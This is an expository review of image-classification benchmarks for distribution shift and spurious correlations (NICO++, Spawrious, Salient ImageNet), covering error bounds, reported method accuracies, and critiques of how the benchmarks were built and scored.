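Let $\mathcal{D}_{tr}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{te}$ be the distributions of training and test pictures, and $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ the correct labeling rules for each. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(h_1,h_2)$ is the average disagreement between two classifiers on pictures from $\mathcal{D}$. In the simplest case, it is the share of pictures to which they give different labels. The measure of covariate shift is

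$$M_{cov} = \sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_{tr}}(h_1,h_2) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}_{te}}(h_1,h_2)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers under consideration. Suppose two classifiers agree on every training picture but disagree on 30% of the test pictures. $M_{cov}$ is then at least 0.30, because the test set must contain something that the training set lacks. If $\mathcal{H}$ includes every possible function, the measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

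Concept shift is the disagreement between the two labeling rules. Its size depends on whether one counts over training or test pictures, so there are two versions:

$$M^{min}_{cpt} = \min\{\mathcal{L}_{tr}(f_{tr},f_{te}),\, \mathcal{L}_{te}(f_{tr},f_{te})\}, \qquad M^{max}_{cpt} = \max\{\mathcal{L}_{tr}(f_{tr},f_{te}),\, \mathcal{L}_{te}(f_{tr},f_{te})\}.$$

### The two error bounds

Zhang and colleagues use these measures to limit the test error $\varepsilon_{te}(h)$ of any classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ whose training error is $\varepsilon_{tr}(h)$:

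$$M^{max}_{cpt} - M_{cov} - \varepsilon_{tr}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{te}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{tr}(h) + M_{cov} + M^{min}_{cpt}.$$

The proof requires both labeling rules to be in $\mathcal{H}$. The disagreement measure must also be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so that two classifiers that are both close to a third are close to each other.

A classifier that matches the training rule perfectly on the training pictures can depart from it by at most $M_{cov}$ on the test pictures. The training rule may also be wrong for some test pictures, so the upper bound adds the concept shift to $M_{cov}$. The lower bound uses similar reasoning. If the training and test rules disagree on half the test pictures, a classifier that follows the training rule gets that half wrong. It can avoid some of these errors only by departing from the training rule, again by at most $M_{cov}$.

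The table gives the published estimates and the bounds they imply for a classifier with no training errors. PACS, DomainNet and Office-Home show the same objects in different styles, such as photographs and drawings. VLCS combines four photo collections, and MNIST-M puts handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds.

| Benchmark | $M_{cov}$ | $M^{min}_{cpt}$ | $M^{max}_{cpt}$ | Lower bound on test error | Upper bound on test error |
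|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 | 0.212 | 0.759 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 | 0.310 | 0.549 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 | 0.267 | 0.559 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 | 0.267 | 0.591 |
| MNIST-M | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.449 | 0.224 | 0.468 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 | −0.146 | 0.490 |

For PACS, the lower bound is 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212. Taken literally, this means every classifier that fits the training data perfectly must get at least 21% of the test pictures wrong. For NICO++, the bound is 0.192 − 0.338 = −0.146. An error rate can't be negative, so this bound doesn't rule out perfect accuracy.

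Zhang and colleagues conclude that NICO++ is a better test of generalization. Its images differ as much between contexts as PACS images do between styles, but its labels stay consistent enough for a good method to succeed. They also argue that a large covariate shift and a small concept shift make it easier to distinguish methods on a benchmark. The bounds give little support for this argument, because they leave a range of about 55 points for PACS and 49 for NICO++.

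The larger problem is how Zhang and colleagues estimated concept shift. Nobody knows the rules $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ exactly, so they trained one network on each set and used the networks in their place. But a person can recognize a dog in both a photograph and a sketch, so the true concept shift in PACS must be close to zero. The estimate of 0.537 mostly measures how badly a network trained on one style does on another. The low figure for NICO++ may likewise partly mean that networks generalize more easily across its contexts.

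The covariate estimates are also uncertain. $M_{cov}$ is the largest difference that any pair of classifiers can produce, but training finds only one pair. The true value may therefore be higher, and the lower bound on error may be too strict. Zhang and colleagues used five randomly chosen categories per run, with two contexts or styles for training and two for testing, so the figures don't describe all 80 categories of NICO++. The gap between NICO++ and PACS (0.338 against 0.325) is smaller than the reported spread of either estimate.

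### Results on unseen contexts

The main experiments test domain generalization. In the first split of 2022, the training contexts were grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim, and the test contexts were sand, winter, outdoor and dark. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 77.5% with ERM, which Zhang and colleagues listed as "Deepall", and about 79.5% with the best methods. An "oracle" network trained on other pictures from the test contexts scored 85.6%.

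The final version, *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023), has a different main test. Only six of the ten common contexts were public by then, and the researchers tested on two at a time while training on the other four. *nico plus*, the official code repository, sets the number of classes to 60. These are overall accuracies with a ResNet-50:

| Method | First split, 2022 | Three pairs of contexts, 2023 |
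|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| GroupDRO | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| CORAL | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| SWAD | 79.5% | 78.7% |
| EoA | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| SagNet | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| MixStyle | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Oracle | 85.6% | 89.0% |

SWAD and EoA average the network's weights over many training steps, and EoA also combines several networks. They were among the best methods in both versions, though neither beat ERM by much more than two points. SagNet and MixStyle are designed to make a network less sensitive to image style. SagNet went from slightly below ERM to 1.5 points above it, while MixStyle went from matching ERM to more than six points below it.

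IRM's result changed the most, from nine points below ERM in 2022 to level with it in 2023. The contexts and classes had changed, but tuning may be the main reason. The settings file in *nico plus* puts the weight on IRM's penalty between 0.00001 and 0.1, whereas Yang and colleagues searched from 0.1 to 100,000 in SubpopBench, with a default of 100. With a penalty as small as the one in *nico plus*, IRM is close to ordinary training, which would explain why the two methods scored almost the same. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that IRM's penalty is harmless on NICO++, let alone useful.

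Small differences in score are more reliable on NICO++ than on older benchmarks. Repeating ERM with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.10 points on NICO++, compared with 0.82 on PACS. Using test-context data to choose the model improved ERM by 0.39 points on NICO++, compared with 2.66 on PACS. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to low concept shift, though the larger size of NICO++ probably helps too.

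The average also hides large differences between contexts. In another split, they trained on sand, winter, dark, grass, water and autumn:

| Test context | ERM | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 79.9% | 83.7% | 3.8 points |
| Outdoor | 77.4% | 83.6% | 6.2 points |
| Dim | 74.9% | 84.3% | 9.4 points |
| Indoor | 58.2% | 79.1% | 21.0 points |

All these results come from the same pretrained ResNet-50. The training contexts in this split are mostly outdoors, so the network was trained on many scenes like those labeled "rock" or "outdoor" but probably few rooms. The best method, EoA, raised indoor accuracy only to 60.7%. Changing the test contexts affects the score far more than switching among the better methods.

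Pretraining also matters more than the choice of method. Without it, ERM with a ResNet-50 fell from 77.5% to 54.0% on the first split, and the best method, StableNet, reached 56.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that ImageNet's varied backgrounds may already include the settings that are supposed to be new. For similar reasons, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends comparing methods that start from random weights or from pretraining without labels. This would make the contexts closer to unseen but the test less like normal practice, where most people start from a pretrained network.

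### When the context can mislead

In the main experiments, every class appears in every training context, so the context predicts the class only weakly. A network can lose accuracy on winter scenes without having learned to associate snow with a particular animal, because snow can hide an animal's legs or change the colors.

In their "random" setting, Zhang and colleagues link categories to contexts more strongly. For each category, they draw two common contexts that supply most of the training images, 12 contexts that supply 50 images each, and six for the test. They draw separately for each category, so grass might be a main training context for dogs and a misleading test context for cats.

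In the "compositional" setting, the main training contexts come from four contexts that never appear in the test. The network can still learn a spurious correlation from the images in these contexts, but that correlation would not mislead it on any test image.

| Method (pretrained ResNet-50) | Random | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| SWAD | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| EoA | 76.2% | 79.6% |
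| StableNet | 77.4% | 78.2% |
| Oracle | 84.6% | 86.2% |

ERM scores 3.8 points lower in the random setting. Misleading contexts explain only part of that gap, because the oracle also scores 1.6 points lower and the number of test contexts differs. StableNet, which comes from the same research group as NICO++, weights the training images to make the network's features less dependent on each other. It beats ERM by 3.2 points in the random setting but by only 0.2 in the compositional one, which we would expect if StableNet mainly weakens the link between object and context.

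StableNet's lead is less clear with other networks. With a pretrained ResNet-18, it beat ERM in the random setting, 67.3% to 64.8%, but FACT, which alters the training images by mixing parts of their frequency spectra, scored 68.4%. With an untrained ResNet-50, StableNet was again first, at 53.0% against 51.1% for ERM.

### From unseen contexts to 360 groups

The version of NICO++ in SubpopBench is a different test. Yang and colleagues started from the training data of a 2022 competition based on NICO++. *SimpleDG* (2022), an entry in that competition, describes two tracks. In one, all categories share the same contexts and participants receive the context labels. In the other, the contexts differ between categories and there are no context labels. Yang and colleagues used the first track, which has 60 classes and six contexts (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water), and treated each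 class-context pair as a group, giving 360 groups.

They set aside 25 images from each pair for validation and 50 for testing, and trained on the rest. Pairs with fewer than 75 images contributed no training images but stayed in the validation and test sets. The final sets have 62,657 training, 8,726 validation and 17,483 test images. If every pair had supplied its full share, there would be 9,000 validation and 18,000 test images, so at least 11 pairs have fewer than 50 test images.

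| | Zhang and colleagues' main test | SubpopBench version |
|---|---|---|
| Test contexts | Absent from training for every class | Present in training for most classes |
| Pairs without training images | All pairs in the test | Only pairs with fewer than 75 images |
| Score | Accuracy over all test images | Accuracy on the worst of 360 groups |
| ERM, pretrained ResNet-50 | 77.1% | 35.0% |

If the network trained on foxes in water, the original test would exclude that pair, but the converted test usually includes it. Most groups are now difficult because they have few examples rather than because the setting is new. The removed pairs are cases of attribute generalization. The score also changes from an average to the minimum across groups, so a method could improve on most of the 360 groups without raising it.

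The conversion doesn't create a strong spurious correlation either. Yang and colleagues measured the link between class $Y$ and context $A$ in each training set by normalized mutual information,

$$\frac{2I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is the information that one variable gives about the other and $H$ is the uncertainty in each. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.13 for MetaShift and 0.04 for NICO++. With only six contexts for 60 classes, NICO++ could not reach 1, but its maximum would still be about 0.6. Knowing the context therefore tells a network very little about the class, and a low worst-group score on this version is much weaker evidence of reliance on context than the same score on Waterbirds.

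## What does Spawrious gain by generating its pictures?

Spawrious consists of generated images that look like photographs. A text-to-image model draws each dog together with its surroundings, so the pictures have no pasted edges, and researchers can produce as many images of any combination of breed and background as they need. NICO++ has few images of some objects in some contexts because it depends on what people have photographed and put online. Lynch and colleagues use their control over the images to create correlations of a chosen strength, which they think MetaShift and NICO lack.

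### From prompt to picture

Lynch and colleagues started with a template for prompts, the short descriptions that tell a text-to-image model what to draw. The template has slots for the dog's breed, the setting, and details such as fur, pose and time of day. The researchers filled the slots in many combinations and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a widely used model from 2022.

A text-to-image model sometimes leaves out part of what the prompt describes. Spawrious therefore used a second model, ViT-GPT2, to caption each picture, then searched the captions for keywords and discarded pictures whose captions did not fit the prompt.

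The final collection has 152,064 images of four dog breeds (bulldog, corgi, dachshund and labrador) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain), with 6,336 images for each of the 24 pairs of breed and setting. The benchmark has two designs, one-to-one and many-to-many, each with three levels of difficulty. The breeds are equally represented in both the training and test sets, which rules out class imbalance as a cause of errors.

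### One-to-one: a background for each breed

In the one-to-one design, each breed has a background of its own, and all four breeds share a fifth. The training data come in two environments, as IRM and CORAL require. Let $b_i$ be the background that belongs to breed $c_i$, and $b_0$ the shared one. In environment $e$, the shares are

$$P_e(b_i \mid c_i) = \mu_e, \qquad P_e(b_0 \mid c_i) = 1-\mu_e, \qquad \mu_1 = 0.97, \;\; \mu_2 = 0.87.$$

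In the test, the backgrounds move to other breeds. The Hard version works like this:

| Breed | Main training background | Shared training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Beach | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Beach | Jungle |

Suppose each training environment has 1,000 dachshunds. The first has 970 on mountains and 30 on beaches, and the second has 870 on mountains and 130 on beaches. Overall, 92% of the dachshunds are on mountains. In the test, all the dachshunds are in snow, where most of the labradors were during training.

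A network that used only the background would correctly classify the 92% of training pictures whose background indicates the breed. It could also guess a quarter of the beach pictures correctly, for a training accuracy of 94%, but it would get every test picture wrong. Training on the beach pictures somewhat encourages a network to learn what the dogs look like, since the beach is no evidence of the breed. But no training picture shows a dachshund in snow, so the one-to-one tests also test attribute generalization.

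### Many-to-many: two breeds, two backgrounds

The many-to-many design divides the breeds into two pairs, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and four of the backgrounds into two pairs, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The combinations that occur are

$$\text{training: } (C_1 \times S_1) \cup (C_2 \times S_2), \qquad \text{test: } (C_1 \times S_2) \cup (C_2 \times S_1).$$

For example, the training set may show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt and in jungle, and labradors and corgis in snow and on beaches. The test set then swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds.

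This design leaves no counterexamples in training. Every dog in snow is a labrador or a corgi, and there is no background shared by all the breeds to weaken the rule. The network has to examine the dog to tell a labrador from a corgi, because both appear in snow, but it can tell a labrador from a bulldog by the background alone. A network that used the background to choose the pair of breeds, and the dog to choose the breed within the pair, would score 100% on the training distribution and 0% on the test.

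Most of the methods described earlier can learn little from this training data about which links are spurious. GroupDRO and reweighting can only emphasize groups that exist in the data, and every existing group follows the rule. IRM relies on differences between environments. Bulldogs are on dirt in one environment and in jungle in the other, but snow and beaches go with labradors and corgis in both, so nothing in the training data shows that this link is spurious. In the one-to-one design, IRM can at least use the drop from 97% to 87% between environments.

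### The original results

Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods, two of which are new to this report. CausIRL penalizes differences between mixtures of features from different environments. MMD-AAE combines the MMD penalty with an autoencoder, a network that compresses the features and then reconstructs them. The scores below are accuracies on the shifted test, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. All columns except the last are for ResNet-50.

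| Method | One-to-one Easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Average, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 63.5% |
| IRM | 75.5% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% | 71.9% | 60.6% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
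| CausIRL | 89.3% | 78.6% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| MMD-AAE | 78.8% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 54.4% | 70.2% | 71.9% |

On new pictures from the training distribution, every method reached 98–99% accuracy. In the many-to-many design, the background alone narrows the answer to two breeds at best, so the networks must have learned to tell the breeds in each pair apart to score that high. But on the Hard test, ERM with ResNet-50 fell to 58.7%, and the best method, CausIRL, reached 68.9%.

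The errors suggest that the backgrounds caused them. In one-to-one Hard, ERM's most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador, and the test dachshunds stand in snow, which mostly appeared with labradors in training. Lynch and colleagues also show bulldogs misclassified as whichever breed had their test background in training. This is good evidence of a spurious correlation, though testing the same dogs on neutral backgrounds would show how many of the mistakes happen because the breeds look alike.

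MMD-AAE had the highest average with ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but dropped to 70.2% with the larger ResNet-50, roughly tied with ERM at the bottom. The other two leaders, CORAL and CausIRL, kept their advantage. Their order with ResNet-50 is uncertain because CausIRL's published average is 77.2%, but its six scores average 77.7%, which would put it ahead of CORAL.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is a newer type of network and was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k collection, but it averaged 59.4% with ERM, below even ResNet-18.

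### What "Hard" means

All three one-to-one levels use the same correlation strengths, 97% and 87%. The levels also overlap in their backgrounds. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) notes that Easy uses desert, jungle, dirt and snow, while Hard uses jungle, mountain, snow and desert. The levels differ mainly in which breed is paired with which background.

Lynch and colleagues graded the splits by how well an ERM classifier did on them, but offered no theory of why some are harder. They built one-to-one Easy and many-to-many Hard during early experiments and found the other four through a random search, with 20 trials for each design. Four breeds and six settings allow 270 many-to-many splits, of which the benchmark includes three.

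Grading the splits by ERM's scores also makes the comparison slightly unfair to ERM. ERM may have scored badly on some splits by chance, and the splits were not selected for low scores by the other methods.

The difficulty grades match the accuracy of ERM with ResNet-18, which falls from Easy to Medium to Hard in both the one-to-one and many-to-many designs. They are less reliable for other combinations of method and network. With ResNet-50, Medium was harder than Hard for ERM, CORAL and CausIRL in the many-to-many design, and for GroupDRO and CausIRL in the one-to-one design.

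The tuning adds more uncertainty. Lynch and colleagues searched for settings only on one-to-one Easy and many-to-many Hard, then reused them on the other splits of the same design. They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay with ERM, and up to 10 values of the settings specific to each of the other methods. They selected models by accuracy on held-out training data. Since all the methods reach 98–99% on the training distribution, that criterion can hardly distinguish a network that relies on the background from one that doesn't.

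A fair benchmark should still choose models without using the test distribution, but training runs that look equally good can then differ widely on the test. ERM's score on one-to-one Hard with ResNet-50 has a published spread of 0.09, probably a fraction, which would mean nine percentage points.

The score is average accuracy on the shifted test, not worst-group accuracy. All the test groups break the training correlation, so the average is more informative than it would be on test data that mostly follow that correlation. It can still hide very low accuracy on one group, as later results show.

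### Newer scores

Roder and Schweighofer ran Spawrious again in 2026 with a pretrained ResNet-50. Each cell gives the average accuracy they reported, followed by the worst-group accuracy.

| Method | One-to-one Easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3 / 89.1% | 80.8 / 34.5% | 87.9 / 71.7% | 93.0 / 81.1% | 80.4 / 50.7% | 74.9 / 51.3% |
| DFR | 94.1 / 89.6% | 83.8 / 45.2% | 86.5 / 64.5% | 91.0 / 75.8% | 80.7 / 49.8% | 67.7 / 39.1% |
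| GroupDRO | 95.1 / 91.9% | 86.9 / 54.9% | 90.5 / 80.1% | 92.2 / 77.6% | 79.0 / 47.3% | 71.5 / 47.1% |
| CORAL | 94.7 / 91.3% | 83.1 / 43.0% | 88.6 / 71.0% | 93.2 / 81.4% | 81.7 / 54.0% | 74.0 / 49.8% |
| AutoBackSwap | 95.8 / 88.9% | 91.5 / 72.5% | 92.7 / 81.4% | 97.0 / 92.6% | 91.2 / 78.0% | 85.7 / 64.3% |

Ordinary training (ERM) now averages about 85% over the six splits, 15 points above its 2023 average and more than seven above the best robustness method of that year. The old and new results both used a pretrained ResNet-50 and the same pictures, so different training settings or pretrained weights probably explain most of the gain. The 2023 figures therefore overstate how hard Spawrious is for a well-tuned network.

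Averages over all the splits are the safest scores to compare across papers, because the many-to-many names are ambiguous. Roder and Schweighofer found that the Spawrious paper and the official code differ in which groups they assign to which level, and they followed the code. Scores labelled "many-to-many Medium" in two papers may therefore come from different splits.

On one-to-one Medium, ERM averages 80.8% but gets only 34.5% on the worst group. This test has four groups of equal size, so the other three must average about 96%, and a single pair of breed and background accounts for most of the errors. Every method in the table has a lower worst-group score on Medium than on Hard.

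GroupDRO helps in the one-to-one design, where it raises the worst-group score on Medium by 20 points. But on many-to-many Hard, DFR, GroupDRO and CORAL all score below ERM on both measures, as expected when the training data contain no counterexamples. In 2023, CORAL beat ERM by nine points on that level, which was harder to explain, and the lead did not reappear.

The methods that do well on many-to-many Hard separate the dog from its background. AutoBackSwap and an earlier method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg both train on edited pictures, and both reach 85.7% on average. They also have extra information about where the dog is. AutoBackSwap has the dog's position marked on a coarse grid in 400 training images, while the earlier method has a detailed outline of the dog in every training image.

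Generic variation in the training pictures does not have the same effect. When Roder and Schweighofer added color changes and blended or spliced pairs of training images, ERM's average on many-to-many Hard dropped from 74.9% to 45.2%. They suspect that these changes make the model rely more on backgrounds.

Pretraining again makes a large difference. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports that training on the full Spawrious training set gave 81% test accuracy with DINOv2 and 37% with MoCo-v3, both pretrained without labels. The gap was much larger than on standard datasets. The study also condensed the training set into a few artificial images for each network. The images made with DINOv2 show recognizable dogs, but only the backgrounds are clear in those made with MoCo-v3. This fits the view that MoCo-v3's features favored the background, though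 the condensed images are only indirect evidence of how the classifier made its predictions.

Roder and Schweighofer have also applied the many-to-many design to vehicles. Their Spurious Vehicles dataset has 4,096 images, generated by the newer FLUX.1-schnell, of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. ERM with ResNet-50 averaged 37.9%, far below its 74.9% on the hardest Spawrious level. AutoBackSwap reached 95.3%, so the vehicles are recognizable and the low ERM score is mostly due to context. The many-to-many design can thus be much harder than it is in Spawrious, though the new training set is also small, at no more than 2,048 images.

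### Are the dogs the right breed?

A picture's label in Spawrious is the breed named in the prompt, even if the generator drew something else. This matters most if the generator's mistakes depend on the setting. Suppose it tended to draw something like a husky when prompted for a labrador in snow. A classifier trained on labradors in other settings would then lose accuracy in snow, which would look like reliance on the background. Mistakes spread evenly over all the settings would lower the scores without creating this false impression.

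No published study seems to have checked the breeds by hand or measured whether flaws in the pictures affect the results. The caption filter is a weak safeguard, because ViT-GPT2 learned from captions of everyday photographs, where the usual word is "dog" rather than the breed.

Research on other generated pictures suggests that some of those in Spawrious may be flawed. In *Human-Guided Image Generation for Expanding Small-Scale Training Image Datasets* (2024), a generator that was asked for Bengal cats produced cats with tiger features, apparently because Bengal is also a region of Asia. *SynArtifact* (2024) collected 1,310 generated images, many of them from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and annotators marked visible flaws in 768. The most common flaws were distorted, missing and duplicated parts. The proportion may be different in Spawrious, which used simpler prompts but an older version of Stable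 Diffusion.

Artefacts could also make the test easier. If the generator gives each breed a typical texture or pose that real dogs don't have, a network could use it to recognize the breed. High accuracy on Spawrious would then be weaker evidence that a method works on photographs.

The best evidence that the labels are mostly right comes from models that never trained on Spawrious. Roder and Schweighofer found the dogs using SAM3, a model that outlines the object named in a prompt. It failed on fewer than 0.1% of the images, generally because the dog was tiny. This confirms that almost every picture contains a dog, but not that the dog is the labeled breed.

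Spawrious also tests a large CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14, by having it choose among the four breed names. Its average accuracy on the six tests ranged from 92% to 97%. Because this model had not learned the planted correlations, its accuracy suggests that most of the dogs look like the breed on the label. On one-to-one Medium, its worst-group accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 34.5% for ERM, so pictures of the wrong breed are unlikely to explain ERM's failure.

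However, this version of CLIP may share Stable Diffusion's mistakes about what a breed looks like, because both were trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. On one-to-one Easy, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 79.6%, against 89.1% for a network trained with ERM. The dogs in CLIP's worst group could be poor examples of their breed, or CLIP could have its own biases.

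An oracle like the one used for NICO++ would help to settle this. It would be a network trained on all 24 breed-background pairs, and it would show how accurately each pair can be classified when the background doesn't indicate the breed. If it did badly on dachshunds in snow, the problem would be in the pictures. Lynch and colleagues don't include such a network in their comparison.

Generating a whole scene also makes it harder to change the background while keeping the animal fixed. In Waterbirds, whose images are composites, a researcher can keep the bird, replace the background and measure how the prediction changes. Spawrious has no separate layers for the dog and the scene, so a researcher has to cut out the dog with a tool such as SAM3 and fill in the background. This can bring back the editing flaws that generated scenes were supposed to avoid. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu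 (2026) needed matched pictures to study whether a network stops depending on a cue after someone removes it. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, another composite benchmark, for their main experiments, and Spawrious's many-to-many Hard only for additional ones.

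## How were core and spurious regions marked in ImageNet?

MetaShift, NICO++ and Spawrious group whole pictures by context to test whether accuracy falls when the context changes. Researchers at the University of Maryland instead marked regions within each picture to find out which ones a trained network relies on. This approach needs no planted correlation or special training set, so it can test any network that classifies ImageNet pictures. The labels apply to pairs of class and cue, because the same cue can lie outside one object and be essential to another. For example, mountains are background in photographs of Alpine ibexes but part of the object in photographs of volcanoes.

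### From neurons to masks

Outlining every cue by hand in more than a million pictures would be impractical, so Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, relied mainly on a network's neurons to mark the cues. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, each of which responds to some visual pattern. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of their activations. People often can't tell what a neuron responds to, so Singla and Feizi used a robust ResNet-50, whose neurons are easier to interpret. A robust network has been trained to withstand small changes to an image that are designed to fool it (adversarial training).

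Take the class "drake", a male duck. Singla and Feizi averaged each neuron's activation over all the training images that the robust network classified as drakes, then multiplied the average by the neuron's weight in the drake score. For class $i$ and neuron $j$, the importance is

$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j},$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation and $w_{i,j}$ the weight. A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 would add 0.6 to the score. They kept the five most important neurons, which for drakes are numbers 341, 736, 925, 1113 and 1339.

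Five workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged each neuron. Of the images classified as drakes, they saw the five that activated the neuron most, with heat maps that marked the responsible region in red. They also saw copies of the images altered to activate the neuron even more, which helps when the red region covers two things, such as a cougar and some wires. The workers decided whether the region showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious for that class. For drakes, three neurons were core, with regions including the bird's head, and two were spurious, with regions including the water.

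To extend these verdicts to more images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 drake images that activated each neuron most, about 5% of the class. They turned each heat map into a soft mask, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. Workers then compared the heat maps of the most and least activating images in each set. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons in the dataset, most workers said both highlighted the same thing.

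### From 232 classes to 1,000

The first release covered 232 classes, chosen from those that two networks classified best and worst. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the process to all of ImageNet and called the result Salient ImageNet-1M.

| | Salient ImageNet | Salient ImageNet-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Core pairs of class and neuron | 1,000 | 4,370 |
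| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious neuron | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious neurons | 3 | 15 |

In the first release, three classes have only spurious neurons: space bar, miniskirt and seat belt. The same researchers later built Hard ImageNet, which focuses on objects with strong spurious cues.

For the larger release, workers looked at a sample from the 260 images that activated each neuron most and checked whether the heat maps highlighted the same thing from image to image. They did not check whether the masks outlined it accurately. The masks passed for 96.5% of the core pairs and 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the spurious masks are less reliable.

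Singla and colleagues put 226,946 images in the test set and the other 1,054,221 in the training set. Together these make up ImageNet's usual training set, so most pretrained networks have already trained on the test images. This probably inflates their accuracy and may also affect how much they depend on the background.

### Adding noise to one region

The masks make it possible to damage one region and see whether accuracy falls. Singla and Feizi add random noise $z$ to an image $x$ in proportion to a mask $m$:

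$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\sigma$ sets the strength, usually 0.25. Pixels with a mask value of 0 stay the same. If a network does not use a region, noise there should make no difference.

They chose noise over blacking out the region because networks have rarely seen black patches and may fail for that reason alone. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) gives examples that justify this concern, in which masking parts of the picture made a ResNet-50 mistake a panda for a soccer ball and a hen for a spotlight.

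An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 95.5% of the drake images. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy fell when Singla and Feizi added noise to each neuron's region. The size of the noise is its average total magnitude per image.

| Neuron | Verdict | Loss at $\sigma$ = 0.25 | Size of noise | Loss with stronger noise | Size of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Spurious | 46.2 | 55.2 | | |
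| 925 | Spurious | 41.5 | 47.5 | | |
| 1339 | Core | 4.6 | 32.9 | 16.9 | 54.7 |
| 1113 | Core | 1.5 | 36.6 | 16.9 | 60.4 |
| 736 | Core | 0.0 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 55.6 |

At the standard strength, the spurious regions received more noise in total. Increasing the noise in the core regions to a similar amount raised the loss to between 8 and 17 points, still far below the loss for the spurious regions, so the amount of noise explains only part of the difference. However, each core mask covers only part of the duck, and the network may still recognize the duck from the remaining parts. Testing one part at a time can therefore understate how much the network relies on the whole animal.

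The same cue also matters more for some classes than for others. Neuron 925, which evidently responds to water, is spurious for several classes. Adding noise to its region lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 27.7 points on hippopotamuses, but only 4.6 on black swans and 3.1 on American coots.

### Core accuracy and relative core sensitivity

Singla and Feizi define core accuracy as accuracy on images with noise in the spurious regions and a clear object, and spurious accuracy as accuracy on images with noise on the object. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. In the first study, a ResNet-50, a Wide ResNet-50-2 and two EfficientNets lost about the same amount of accuracy whether the noise was in the core or the spurious regions. Singla and Feizi concluded that these networks do not distinguish between the two.

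That comparison had two flaws, which Singla and colleagues later corrected. The two accuracies came from different sets of images, and the spurious masks sometimes covered much of the object. The revised test uses the same images for both. It combines an image's core masks by taking the highest value at each pixel, then widens the result by 30 pixels in every direction to cover more of the object. Everything outside this mask, $\tilde{c}$, counts as spurious:

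$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x \in D_i} \mathbb{1}\left[h\big(x + \sigma\, z \odot (1-\tilde{c})\big) = i\right]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes, and $D_i$ is the set of test images of class $i$ with at least one core mask. Spurious accuracy uses $\tilde{c}$ in place of $1-\tilde{c}$. The images are only 224 pixels wide, so the widened mask can include a lot of background, such as the water right around a duck.

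A network that tolerates noise well will have a small gap between the two accuracies whatever it relies on. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) tries to correct for this by dividing the gap by the largest one possible at the same average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}} + \mathrm{acc}_{\text{spurious}}}{2}$$

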